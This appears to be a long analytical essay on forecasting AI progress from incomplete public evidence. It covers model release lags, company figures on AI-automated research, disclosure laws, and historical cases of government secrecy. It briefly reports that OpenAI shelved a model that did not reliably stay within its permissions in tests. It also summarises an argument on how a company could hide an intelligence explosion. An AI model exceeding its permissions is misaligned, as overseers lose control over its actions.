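The most obvious gap in the public evidence is unreleased models. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, but the public would have to wait months to use it. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, give this as one example of a growing class of systems well ahead of anything available to the public. They also mention a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and offers only to its engineers.

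Outsiders also lack figures for training compute, the computing power used to make a model, so sudden improvements are hard to interpret. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, considers whether Anthropic got its unusually large jump in capability by training an unusually large model. If so, later models may return to a slower pace. Leaks suggested that Mythos belonged to a new, larger class of model, but the analyst couldn't find reliable compute estimates for recent models. METR later had the internal data and, as ETV Bharat reports, confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's faster progress. The figures behind that conclusion aren't public.

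Not knowing the results of internal experiments can mislead a forecaster in either direction. *How useful is the information you get*, Buck's post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives examples of both. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI staff probably also learned well before outsiders that simply doing more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on long tasks wouldn't produce massive gains. An outsider who didn't know this could easily have forecast overly fast progress, and Buck notes that one published scenario relied partly on such gains.

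Outsiders don't know how far AI speeds up AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Benchmarks are a poor substitute because, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out, a model's test scores may not reflect how much work it takes over, or whether it speeds up safety research as much as other research.

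### Documented release lags

Buck gives three examples of release lags. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from the AI Futures Project, gives a second figure for Mythos.

| Model | Lag measured from | Lag measured to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | Public release | About 7 months |
| o1 | First known existence of its precursor, Q* (November 2023) | Public release (September 2024) | About 10 months |
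| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use (February 2026) | Published test results | About 1 month |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use (February 2026) | Public release | More than 4 months |

These lags start at different stages of development. OpenAI still had months of work to do on GPT-4 after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Q* was presumably much weaker in November 2023 than the o1 that OpenAI released the following September. The 7-month and 10-month lags therefore overstate how long OpenAI held back a finished product. The one-month lag for Mythos starts later, when staff were already using the model, so it excludes any time between the end of training and internal deployment.

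The two figures for Mythos also show the difference between publishing test results and releasing a model. Forecasters learned a good deal from the results within weeks, but people outside Anthropic and its chosen partners couldn't try the model on problems Anthropic hadn't thought to test.

Later cases in 2026 are harder to put in the table. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it hadn't released (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many came with proofs that a computer can check, so mathematicians could verify those results without access to the model. The public quickly learned about the model's mathematical ability, but the manuscripts don't show how many problems it failed to solve or how it performs outside mathematics.

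Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it didn't reliably stay within its permissions in tests. We therefore know only that its release lag is longer than the time since OpenAI built it. This makes the lag a censored value, like a time horizon beyond the limit of METR's tests. An average of known lags will be too short because it leaves out shelved models.

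### The effect of a lag on forecasts

If capability doubles every D months, a lag of L months hides a factor of

2^(L/D).

Suppose the doubling time D is four months, close to recent estimates for time horizons. The best internal model's time horizon would then be 1.2 times that of the best public model if public releases lag by one month, 3.4 times if they lag by seven months, and 5.7 times if they lag by ten months. If the best public model has a time horizon of 16 hours, the best internal one would have a horizon of about 19, 54 or 91 hours, respectively.

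The two longer lags date from a time of slower progress, so a delay of the same length now hides more. Delaney and Acharya cite METR's earlier figure of about seven months for each doubling. At that rate, the seven-month lag for GPT-4 hid a twofold gain, and the ten-month lag for o1 hid a 2.7-fold gain.

A constant lag changes the dates in a forecast but not the trend. If the public always sees a company's progress L months late, the public curve has the same slope as the internal one but runs L months behind it. For example, if the lag is four months and the public trend reaches a milestone in December 2027, a company will have reached it in August. The lag matters for forecasting when a system first exists, but not for forecasting when the public can use it.

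A changing lag distorts the trend itself. Suppose the lag grows from one month to four over a year. At the start of the year, the public sees what companies had one month earlier, and at the end, what they had four months earlier. Twelve months of public news therefore cover only nine months of internal progress. With a true doubling time of four months, nine months contain 2.25 doublings, so the public sees one doubling every 5.3 months. If the lag grows by g months per month, the apparent doubling time is

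D / (1 − g).

In the example, g is 3/12, or 0.25. If g reaches 1, the public sees no progress at all.

When the lag between internal progress and public news shrinks, progress looks faster than it is, which may have exaggerated some of the recent acceleration. The release of o1 in September 2024 revealed work that had begun by November 2023. The Mythos results appeared around March 2026 and described a model in use since February. By those dates, 18 months of public news covered 27 months of internal progress, which would make a six-month doubling time look like four months.

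That comparison is too extreme to use as a correction, since it pairs the longest known lag with the shortest, and the two lags start at different stages of development. Still, it means a forecaster should check whether companies have become quicker to publish before treating faster public progress as faster research. METR's work at Anthropic is better evidence on this point because it used the scores of unreleased models and still found a large acceleration.

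### What insider access is worth

Buck compares a job at a leading AI company, with all the private information that comes with it, to a crystal ball that shows him what he would know some months from now. He guesses that the two would be equally useful for helping AI go well if the crystal ball looked 2.5 months ahead.

He thinks the most useful inside information is about safety: how companies train models to behave well, what problems come up, and how managers respond. He ranks knowledge of unreleased models second and considers it less valuable than it used to be, because competition now pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. He ranks secret advances in algorithms last, because openly downloadable models aren't far behind the secret ones and reveal a lot about training methods, and because most past changes in model design made little difference to safety.

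Employees also know less than outsiders might imagine. They rely on rumours about their competitors, and their own companies keep some projects secret from most staff. Buck estimates that being a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive. Insiders have also misjudged their own products, as OpenAI's staff did when they didn't expect the public reaction to ChatGPT.

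All this is informal judgment. Buck says his figure is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked, but he doesn't say how many people that was, and he would like someone to do a proper survey. He also has many friends at AI companies and hears plenty of rumours, so someone who relies on published material would learn more than he would from working at one.

The 2.5-month figure is unsuitable as the lag in the formula above, although it would give a modest factor of 1.5. It measures usefulness for safety work, where Buck gives little weight to algorithms, while a forecaster of capabilities might care about them a great deal. The crystal ball also shows more than the job does, because it covers every company, governments and the wider world. An employee might be six months ahead of the public on her own company, have no lead on anything else, and still get an overall figure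 of 2.5 months.

Learning about a model even a few months sooner can also change a forecast substantially. Outsiders learned of an unreleased Anthropic model from a METR report about four months after the model finished training in July 2026. That report was the main reason Kokotajlo moved his median date earlier by more than a year. A delay of a few months matters more when the news changes the expected rate of progress than when it only adds another model to the trend.

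### Whether companies will become more secretive

Buck expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term, as competition forces companies to release models quickly, and then perhaps to grow a lot. He reasons that OpenAI could keep GPT-4 to itself for seven months because it had no close rival. If AI starts to speed up one company's research and that company gets well ahead of the others, it will be able to delay releases too.

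Delaney and Acharya add that a company might want to keep a model that can do AI research to itself, because selling access would give competitors the means to catch up. The more useful the model is for research, the stronger this reason becomes.

A growing release lag could completely hide an acceleration. Suppose a company's doubling time falls from four months to two, and over the following year its release lag grows from one month to seven. Because the lag grows by half a month per month, the public would see a doubling time of 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 months, the same as before. By the end of the year, the company's best internal model would be ahead of its public one by a factor of 2^(7/2), or about 11, compared with 1.2 at the start.

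*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it somewhat unlikely but plausible that a company could keep an intelligence explosion secret, and responds to several objections.

One objection is that too many people would know. The author replies that a small group of senior scientists might direct thousands of AI workers, which the company can monitor completely and whose memories it can erase. It could also use AI to watch its remaining staff and keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive projects. The leak model in the earlier section on searches gives a small group a low chance of exposure, just 0.6% if 50 people know for six months, even at the highest of Grimes's leak rates. But his rates come from government secrets, and Buck's description of the gossip between AI companies suggests that their leak rates are much higher.

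A company could use huge data centres for secret AI research without hiding the buildings. It could build them openly before the secret research began, and a data centre full of AI systems doing research looks much like one that serves customers. An outsider could in principle notice that the company had far more computing power than its customers needed. She would have to know how much each public model uses, though, and the company could give customers a small model that needs little computing power and keep most of its chips for research.

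Money is a harder problem for the company, because investors want to see users and revenue. One estimate of the likely cost of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI research by AI produces extremely fast progress, is $10 billion to $100 billion, though anything from $70 million to $2 trillion seems plausible. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, so private investors might cover much of that range. A company could also keep selling weaker models, or earn money by using its best ones in finance.

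The post's author was less sure about whistleblowers. An employee who announced that the intelligence explosion had begun might sound like one more person exaggerating. One commenter suggested that she would need proof, such as logs of the model doing research on its own or a large amount of internal correspondence. The author became somewhat more optimistic after the discussion. Another participant argued that the record so far counts against secrecy. He also expects cheap models from competitors to do much of what the best ones can, which would lower the reward for getting ahead in private.

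The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly support either side. Companies did delay some of their best models, but mostly for reasons other than to keep a lead secret. Anthropic held Mythos back voluntarily, the US government delayed Claude Fable with export controls and restricted the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. In several of these cases the public knew the model existed, and it knew roughly what Mythos could do. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November, in what ETV Bharat says could be the largest such offering ever. A company preparing to sell shares can't easily stop talking about its progress.

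Longer gaps between internal use and public release aren't enough to show that a company is hiding an acceleration. Forecasters should be more worried if companies also stop publishing test results for unreleased models, particularly if one company seems to be well ahead.

### Company figures on automated research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development requires direct evidence from inside companies, because public benchmarks can't show it. That seems right, but it leaves the company to choose which evidence to publish. The best-known figure so far comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which put the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" at 26% in August 2026. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the share was effectively zero at the start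 of the year. Claude also collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work, and over 30,000 agents are doing research and engineering at the company at any time.

Anthropic both designed and measured the index. Its September post on the pace of AI development said that humans still supervise the work Claude leads, and that Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A model might overestimate how much another version of itself contributed. If it correctly identified all the work Claude leads but also counted 10% of the remaining work by mistake, a true share of 18% would be measured as about 26%.

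The index was below 1% in February. If the rater had been making the same mistake then, the index would have been at least 10%, so a constant bias of this kind can't have produced the rise. A growing bias could have, for instance if Anthropic changed the model that does the rating or if staff began to describe their work differently.

The percentage also depends on how tasks are counted. Suppose staff do 100 tasks a month, and agents then take on 35 small extra tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. An index that counted every task equally would rise from zero to 26%, even though staff would be doing as much work as before. Weighting tasks by how long they would take a person would reduce the problem, but someone would have to estimate those times.

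The index doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The speedup would be larger if Claude's help with the other tasks also saved a lot of time. There would be no speedup if the work Claude leads wasn't holding anything up.

Anthropic has published other figures that bear on speed, and they look inconsistent until one sees what each is comparing:

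| Claim about Anthropic | Who measured it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Anthropic | How much the code matters, and time spent checking it |
| Staff were on average 4 times as productive with Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Delays that faster staff can't remove |
| Research was less than twice as fast as without AI in August 2026 | Anthropic | Progress at other companies |
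| Capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier in October 2026 | METR, from Anthropic's data | Messy tasks that are hard to grade |

The productivity figure comes from Anthropic's own report, as cited in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The effect on the company as a whole could be much smaller. If half the time a project takes is spent waiting for experiments to run, and staff do the other half four times as fast, the project finishes only 1.6 times as fast.

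Figures for code are even less informative about speed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the share of code generated by AI at about 90% by January. The company's later figure of "over 80%" is consistent with that, but the two may not count the same code. An outsider who plotted both on one graph could find a trend that reflects differences in definition more than changes in AI.

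The last two claims in the table use different baselines. The August statement, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), compares Anthropic's research with what it would be if staff had no AI. METR compared progress with an earlier period, when staff already had some help from AI. The AI Futures Project attributes a 1.7-fold speed-up since that period to AI. If AI had already made research 1.2 times as fast in that period, the total speed-up from AI would now be 1.7 × 1.2, or just over 2. Either AI's contribution grew between August and October, or one of the estimates is slightly off. The public evidence is too imprecise to tell which.

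METR's figure has the advantage of coming from an outside group, which had access to internal benchmark scores and interviews with staff. METR doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models. But it had to use Anthropic's records, and according to ETV Bharat, METR warned that the company may have understated its earlier progress. If earlier progress was 20% faster than recorded, a twofold acceleration would fall to about 1.7-fold.

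Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate how fast its research is moving. Faster research impresses investors but may alarm regulators, and while METR was doing its work, Amodei had publicly called for the industry to slow down. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the company's figures are too high. She can give more weight to figures that are hard to manipulate. Chan and colleagues suggest several measures of automation, including capital's share of research spending, which should rise as computers replace staff. An auditor could check this share against the accounts. It would also rise if chips became more expensive or if a company ran larger experiments, so it works best alongside other measures.

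Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, notes that the company published the 26% figure with three measurements meant to show the pace of AI development. Evaluators from several organisations will be able to test these measurements better if Anthropic carries out its plan to place them inside the company with access similar to its employees'. They could rate a random sample of the work themselves and see whether they also arrive at 26%.

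### What disclosure rules would reveal, and to whom

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that companies should test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and disclose the results, without having to share everything about how a model works. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked five companies whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. Of the three that answered, one said before, one said after, and one had completed tests for certain risks beforehand.

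California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is among the first laws to deal explicitly with AI developers' internal use of their own models. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of their assessments of internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical provisions.

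| Rule or proposal | Information about internal models | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Quarterly summaries of risk assessments | State officials, in confidence |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Quarterly summaries, and registration of developers | State officials; the summaries are confidential |
| EU Code of Practice | General safety framework; detailed reports only for models going on the market | EU regulators |
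| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US, proposed) | Code, training data and model weights, on request | Department of Energy |
| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Capabilities, uses, safeguards and internal rules | Summary for the public; details for regulators and trusted reviewers |

California's quarterly summaries do little to help people who forecast from public evidence, because officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government but don't publish them. Kwon and Casper also doubt how much officials will learn from them. Companies submit summaries instead of the underlying test data, and the law gives officials no independent way to verify them. The law also doesn't define how much internal use counts as "extensive", the term that triggers some of its requirements.

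Two other provisions of SB 53 may help forecasters more. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who work on such risks and want to report a concern. An incident report can reveal that a capable model exists, but only after something has gone wrong. Kwon and Casper point out that it does not cover normal operations, which officials would need to know about to recognise an unusual change.

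The other rules have similar gaps. In Europe, a company must update its assessment when a change "materially" undermines the previous one, but the company decides which changes are material. If a model improves a little every day, no single change may count as material. The proposed federal law would give officials the deepest access, but they can only request information if they know a developer has something worth requesting. They would have little reason to ask about a model that never leaves the company.

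Rules that apply only to public releases can make the problem worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that SB 53's requirement to publish a risk report before releasing a model, like the EU's rules and the US government's interventions, could delay public access while internal use continues. If such rules lengthened the release lag by two months over a year, a four-month doubling time would look like 4.8 months to the public. The post tentatively recommends either slowing internal use as well or not delaying the release. It acknowledges that early release has downsides, including misuse and helping other companies' research, and its author is far from confident about the overall balance.

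The proposal by Charnock and colleagues comes closer to what a forecaster needs. Developers would report whenever their use of internal models changed significantly, or every 90 days if that came sooner. They would describe how those models differ from public ones, how they score on a few tests of AI research, what tasks they do, and how long they work without human guidance. If developers complied, outsiders would learn of a much better internal model within about three months. With a four-month doubling time, growth during that lag would be at most a factor of 1.7.

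The list includes one figure that would help to expose a secret acceleration, the share of a company's internal computing used to run its internal models rather than its public ones. A sharp rise would suggest that research was moving to systems nobody outside could see. Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four other disclosures because they impose little burden or risk on companies. These cover the dangerous behaviours a company watches for, the capabilities of its internal models compared with its public ones, its safeguards, and the proportion of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. They worry that publishing computing shares could push competitors to speed up, and suggest giving sensitive figures to regulators or to reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements.

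The list also omits training compute and the results of internal experiments, and the recommended tests may soon be too easy for the best models. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate what its models can do if nobody can check, though they think a written record gives the developer some reason to be honest.

Voluntary reviews show how such checks might work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies couldn't veto the report, and METR states that, except where it says otherwise, they redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But any participant could have left silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew.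 METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that had little to do with its main question. Forecasters can use the report as evidence about the industry as a whole, but it is a poor guide to which company is ahead.

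## Classified government research

Classified government research rarely has an outside reviewer like METR. Forecasters have to judge it from past programmes whose records are now public, tests of how much access to classified information helps intelligence analysts, and rough estimates of what a hidden AI project would need.

### What a government might be hiding

People who suspect that governments know more about AI than the public does can have different secrets in mind. The most dramatic would be a government's own *frontier model*, at least as capable as any company's. A forecaster who learned of one would give an earlier date for when a capability first exists, perhaps by years. Their forecast of when the public can use that capability would change less, since a government would have little reason to sell its model.

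Military and intelligence agencies also use commercial models in secret. In June 2025, Anthropic announced versions of Claude built for US national security agencies, which were already using them on classified networks. Details of that use would help someone predict military spending, accidents or political disputes, but would change a forecast of capabilities much less, because the models are closely related to ones the public can test. A forecaster who read a secret report that a model had planned a complicated operation well would raise the capabilities forecast a little, and would lower it if the report said the model kept failing in the field.

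Governments also keep some information about tests for dangerous capabilities secret. In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, began testing whether Claude models would reveal sensitive information about nuclear weapons. Detailed results of such tests matter more for forecasts of harm and government intervention than for forecasts of general progress.

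As in the four-test example, official silence about a test can be evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a model could seriously help someone build a weapon, and an agency tests it. The agency would publish a reassuring result 60% of the time, but would publish an alarming result only 5% of the time. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, which raises her estimate from 10% to 21%. If the test is about nuclear weapons, silence should probably change her estimate much less, because US law makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment somebody produces it, and the agency would withhold most of the details whatever it found.

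Finally, a government may have intelligence about foreign AI projects, which could raise or lower a forecast of their progress. The intelligence also affects AI development indirectly, because officials who believe a rival is close are more likely to start a project of their own or refuse to slow down, even if they are mistaken. Forecasting policy therefore requires knowing what officials believe, even when those beliefs are too inaccurate to help forecast the technology.

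### How wrong outsiders have been

Five Cold War cases show how far off estimates can be when they are made without the secret facts. In the last three, the estimators included Western governments, which had their own secrets but couldn't see inside the Soviet programme.

| Secret | What people without access believed | What later came out | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | Academics invented it in 1976–77 | GCHQ had the idea in 1970 and working methods by 1974 | 2 to 7 years too late |
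| Differential cryptanalysis | Academics discovered it around 1990 | IBM knew it by 1974 | About 16 years too late |
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Most likely in mid-1953 (CIA, July 1949) | The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 | About 4 years too late |
| Soviet long-range missiles in mid-1961 | 140 to 200 on launchers (US estimate, February 1960) | About 4 | 35 to 50 times too high |
| Soviet biological weapons | A limited programme, or none after the 1972 treaty | Tens of thousands of staff | Far too low |

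GCHQ's lead over outside researchers in public-key cryptography was longer for the basic idea than for usable methods. James Ellis showed in January 1970 that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, almost seven years before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, about three and a half years before three researchers at MIT found essentially the same one. A third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a method for agreeing on a key only about two years before Diffie and Hellman. GCHQ made little use of these discoveries, partly because computers were too slow, so an outsider forecasting when ordinary people would use public-key cryptography would have lost almost nothing by not knowing about them.

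Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of slightly different messages and tracking how the differences spread. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique, they found that the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the US government had adopted in 1977, resisted it surprisingly well. Small changes to the cipher's internal tables would have made it much weaker. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the cipher at IBM, explained that his team had known about the attack and built the tables to withstand it, then kept quiet after talking to the National Security Agency (NSA).

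Outsiders had therefore been wrong about the motive as well as the date, since many had suspected the NSA of planting a weakness in those tables. The NSA did persuade IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key. In 1993, the cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published another attack, linear cryptanalysis, and the cipher had no special protection against it. This suggests that the designers were some 16 years ahead of public research on one technique but hadn't thought of a closely related one.

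The "missile gap" was an error in the opposite direction. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American analysts knew that it could build long-range missiles but not how many it had chosen to build. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and Nikita Khrushchev was boasting about mass production. The analysts based their estimates largely on what Soviet factories could have produced. By September 1961, satellites had photographed most of the likely sites, and the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

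The same intelligence community had expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, partly because it didn't know how much Soviet spies had stolen. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured Soviet scientists that the design wasn't American disinformation. The Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without their help, so espionage mainly affected the date, which the CIA was trying to predict.

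The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a state can hide a large weapons effort behind a civilian one. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, then expanded its work through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found this plausible. American officials suspected that a weapons programme was responsible, but they didn't realise how large it was until after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

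The two cryptography cases are the best guide to a lead that a forecaster's own government might be hiding, and both suggest that outsiders underestimate it. But in the early 1970s governments employed most of the experts on ciphers, and only a handful of academics worked on them, whereas today most AI experts work outside government. The cryptography leads of 2 to 16 years arose when governments had hardly any competition, so they may not be a good estimate of a hidden government lead in AI.

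### Secrets that came out are a selected sample

GCHQ acknowledged its work in 1997, two decades after academics had repeated it, and Coppersmith spoke publicly only after Biham and Shamir had published. If governments usually disclose a discovery only after outsiders have made it too, the public record is missing the discoveries that outsiders haven't yet made.

Suppose an agency made five discoveries in 1975, and academics took 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 years to match them. Someone studying the record in 1990 would see only the leads of 2, 5 and 10 years and calculate an average of 5.7 years, although the true average is 15.4.

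The record also omits fields in which the agency never had a lead, because it has nothing to declassify in them. If there were ten such fields, the agency's average lead across all 15 would be 5.1 years. The historian's 5.7 would then be roughly right for a field picked at random, but only because two large errors cancelled. A forecaster can't assume that the errors cancel in reality. She also can't use the famous cases to work out how often governments are ahead, since nobody has a list of the secret programmes that failed. A few failures have become public, such as the US government's attempts to spy using psychic powers, which cost about $20 million before they ended in 1995.

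Cases involving foreign programmes become known for different reasons. The world learned about Biopreparat because a senior scientist defected and the Soviet Union then collapsed, so a similar programme in a more stable country might still be secret. Intelligence failures also attract more attention than successes. Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that many scholars and officials think critics of US intelligence have generalised from a handful of cases. Nobody can check whether those cases are typical, because the agencies don't systematically score their own estimates. The missile gap is famous partly because it was such a large mistake, and ordinary estimates were probably much more accurate.

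### Intelligence analysts against outside forecasters

One set of questions allows a comparison between people with access to classified information and people without it. Between 2010 and 2020, the US intelligence community sponsored two methods of combining forecasts from large groups, though Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) write that it struggled to work them into its analysis.

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market ran on a classified network. Government analysts used points instead of money to trade shares in possible events, and the price of a share served as the group's probability for that event. The Good Judgment Project, an academic team, recruited thousands of volunteers without access to classified information. Most of the volunteers entered probabilities directly, and the team combined them with an algorithm. Seth Goldstein, who managed the research programme for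 the government, compared the two sets of forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014.

He used the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) gives scores of 0.23 for the analysts' market and 0.15 for the project's best algorithm, which makes the algorithm's error about 35% smaller.

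The study didn't test whether *superforecasters*, the small group with the best records, could outperform the analysts on their own. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, acknowledge that the winning algorithm also used ordinary forecasters' predictions, and that nobody has data comparing superforecasters alone with the analysts. In November 2013, the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that top outside forecasters had done about 30% better than analysts who could read intercepts, and others later repeated this as a victory for superforecasters. When his column appeared, fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed.

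#### Whether the gap came from the algorithm

In their review, technicalities and colleagues argue that much of the gap probably came from how the two sides combined their forecasts. The volunteers' prediction market performed about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The volunteers were clearly ahead only when the algorithm gave more weight to people with good records and relevant expertise, then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%.

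The last step, which pushes the average away from 50%, recovers some of the evidence that averaging loses. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each now forecasts 67%, so their average is also 67%. Someone who had all three pieces would multiply the ratios and get odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. But if all three forecasters had read the same report, 67% would have been right and the adjustment would have made the group overconfident. Analysts who read many of the same secret reports might therefore gain less from the algorithm than scattered volunteers did.

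Nobody has run that experiment, so the size of the algorithm's contribution is a guess. In the discussion of the review, one critic said some of the difference might be explained by the volunteers' pay, which was $150 in gift cards for a year's work. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a paper on forecasting for governments, mentioned research showing that people give too much weight to information they know is secret. He also doubted that the market measured expert opinion, since a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the rouble for fun. The researchers picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, although they reported that several others came within 2% of it.

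The near-tie between the two markets is the most useful result for judging the value of secret information, because their methods were similar but only the analysts, not the volunteers, had access to it. Access may still have helped the analysts. Prediction markets work badly with few traders, and a classified market can't admit everyone, so a shortage of traders might have cancelled out the benefit of better information.

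#### Reading the secret reports

A second study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), compared 99 forecasts from 41 restricted intelligence reports with the analysts' market's forecasts on the same questions. Some of the government's leading specialists wrote the reports. Because the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each seemed to imply. On average, the market's forecasts were off by 30 percentage points and the reports' by 42. The market's access to fresher news explained little of the gap, since the reports' error fell only to 39 points when the readers adjusted the forecasts for current events.

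Everyone in that comparison had access to secret information, so it can't show how much access helps. The readers' own probabilities, given before and after reading the reports, are better evidence. Their first guesses were 37 points off, which was better than the reports. After reading, they were more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that chance could easily produce. The reports did contain something useful. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from a report's own forecast, and 32 of those moves improved accuracy, presumably because the reader had learned from the background analysis and rejected the conclusion.

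The psychologist David Mandel replied in *Too soon to tell* (2019) that the study couldn't yet establish that the market was better than the reports. One difficulty is that the reports' scores depended heavily on who read them. Technicalities and colleagues note his finding that readers who were better forecasters also extracted better forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. With only five readers, it is hard to separate the quality of the reports from the readers' skill.

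### Why this may not apply to a secret technical programme

Together, the studies suggest that access to classified information helps less than most people would expect in forecasting ordinary geopolitical questions, such as whether fighting will break out before a certain date. The answers depend on many decisions that nobody has made yet, and newspapers carry much of the relevant evidence. Harvard Kennedy School's (2026) report on a panel with the psychologist Philip Tetlock attributes superforecasters' success to habits such as thinking in probabilities and updating on new evidence, rather than to inside knowledge.

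Those habits help much less when the answer already exists but is classified. Suppose forecasters are asked whether an agency has trained a model better than any company's. An outsider with perfect judgement might reasonably say 3%, while someone who works on the model would say 100%, and no method of combining outsiders' guesses would close that gap. In Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment concedes that his forecasters add little when there isn't much public information, for example when politicians decide on the basis of classified data.

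The contests also left out questions of this kind almost by design, because organisers need answers they can announce. The organisers in Stastny and Lehner's study relied mainly on outlets such as Reuters and BBC News. Even an intelligence analyst with a security clearance might know nothing about a secret technical programme, because governments restrict the most sensitive projects to people who need to know about them. Harry Truman was vice-president for nearly three months but learned the details of the atomic bomb only after he became president in April 1945. A contest between ordinary analysts and the public therefore provides little evidence about what the few people inside such a project could tell a forecaster.

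### The workshop on a US-led project

The most careful public forecast of government involvement in advanced AI comes from a three-hour online workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, some of whom had worked for the Department of Defense or the CIA, estimated who would build the first "AIR-10", a system that makes leading research teams ten times as productive at finding better algorithms and model designs. In principle, judges could test for it by comparing what a team does in one week using the system to what it does in ten weeks using no AI newer than 2022.

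A project counted as government-led only if the US government decided when to start and stop development and also acquired the finished model. Buying a model that a company had already built didn't count, and neither did strict regulation. Assuming somebody in the US builds an AIR-10 by the end of 2035, the participants gave an average 34% chance that a government-led project builds the first one. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%.

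The participants split the 34% as follows:

| Form of the project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories under government leadership | 14% |
| One company working under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| Government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| Company that the government takes over partway through | 4% |
| Company that the government legally compels | 3% |

The participants saw historical figures on 35 American innovations, which the organisers had classified by who led them. The government's share was 78% for very expensive projects, 57% for technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, and 23% for past advances in AI. A tool that weighted every category equally produced an estimate of 59%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing these figures, but the group still ended far below 59%. Their main reasons for staying lower were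 that the government would prefer to let companies lead, and that it might act too slowly if AIR-10 arrived within a few years.

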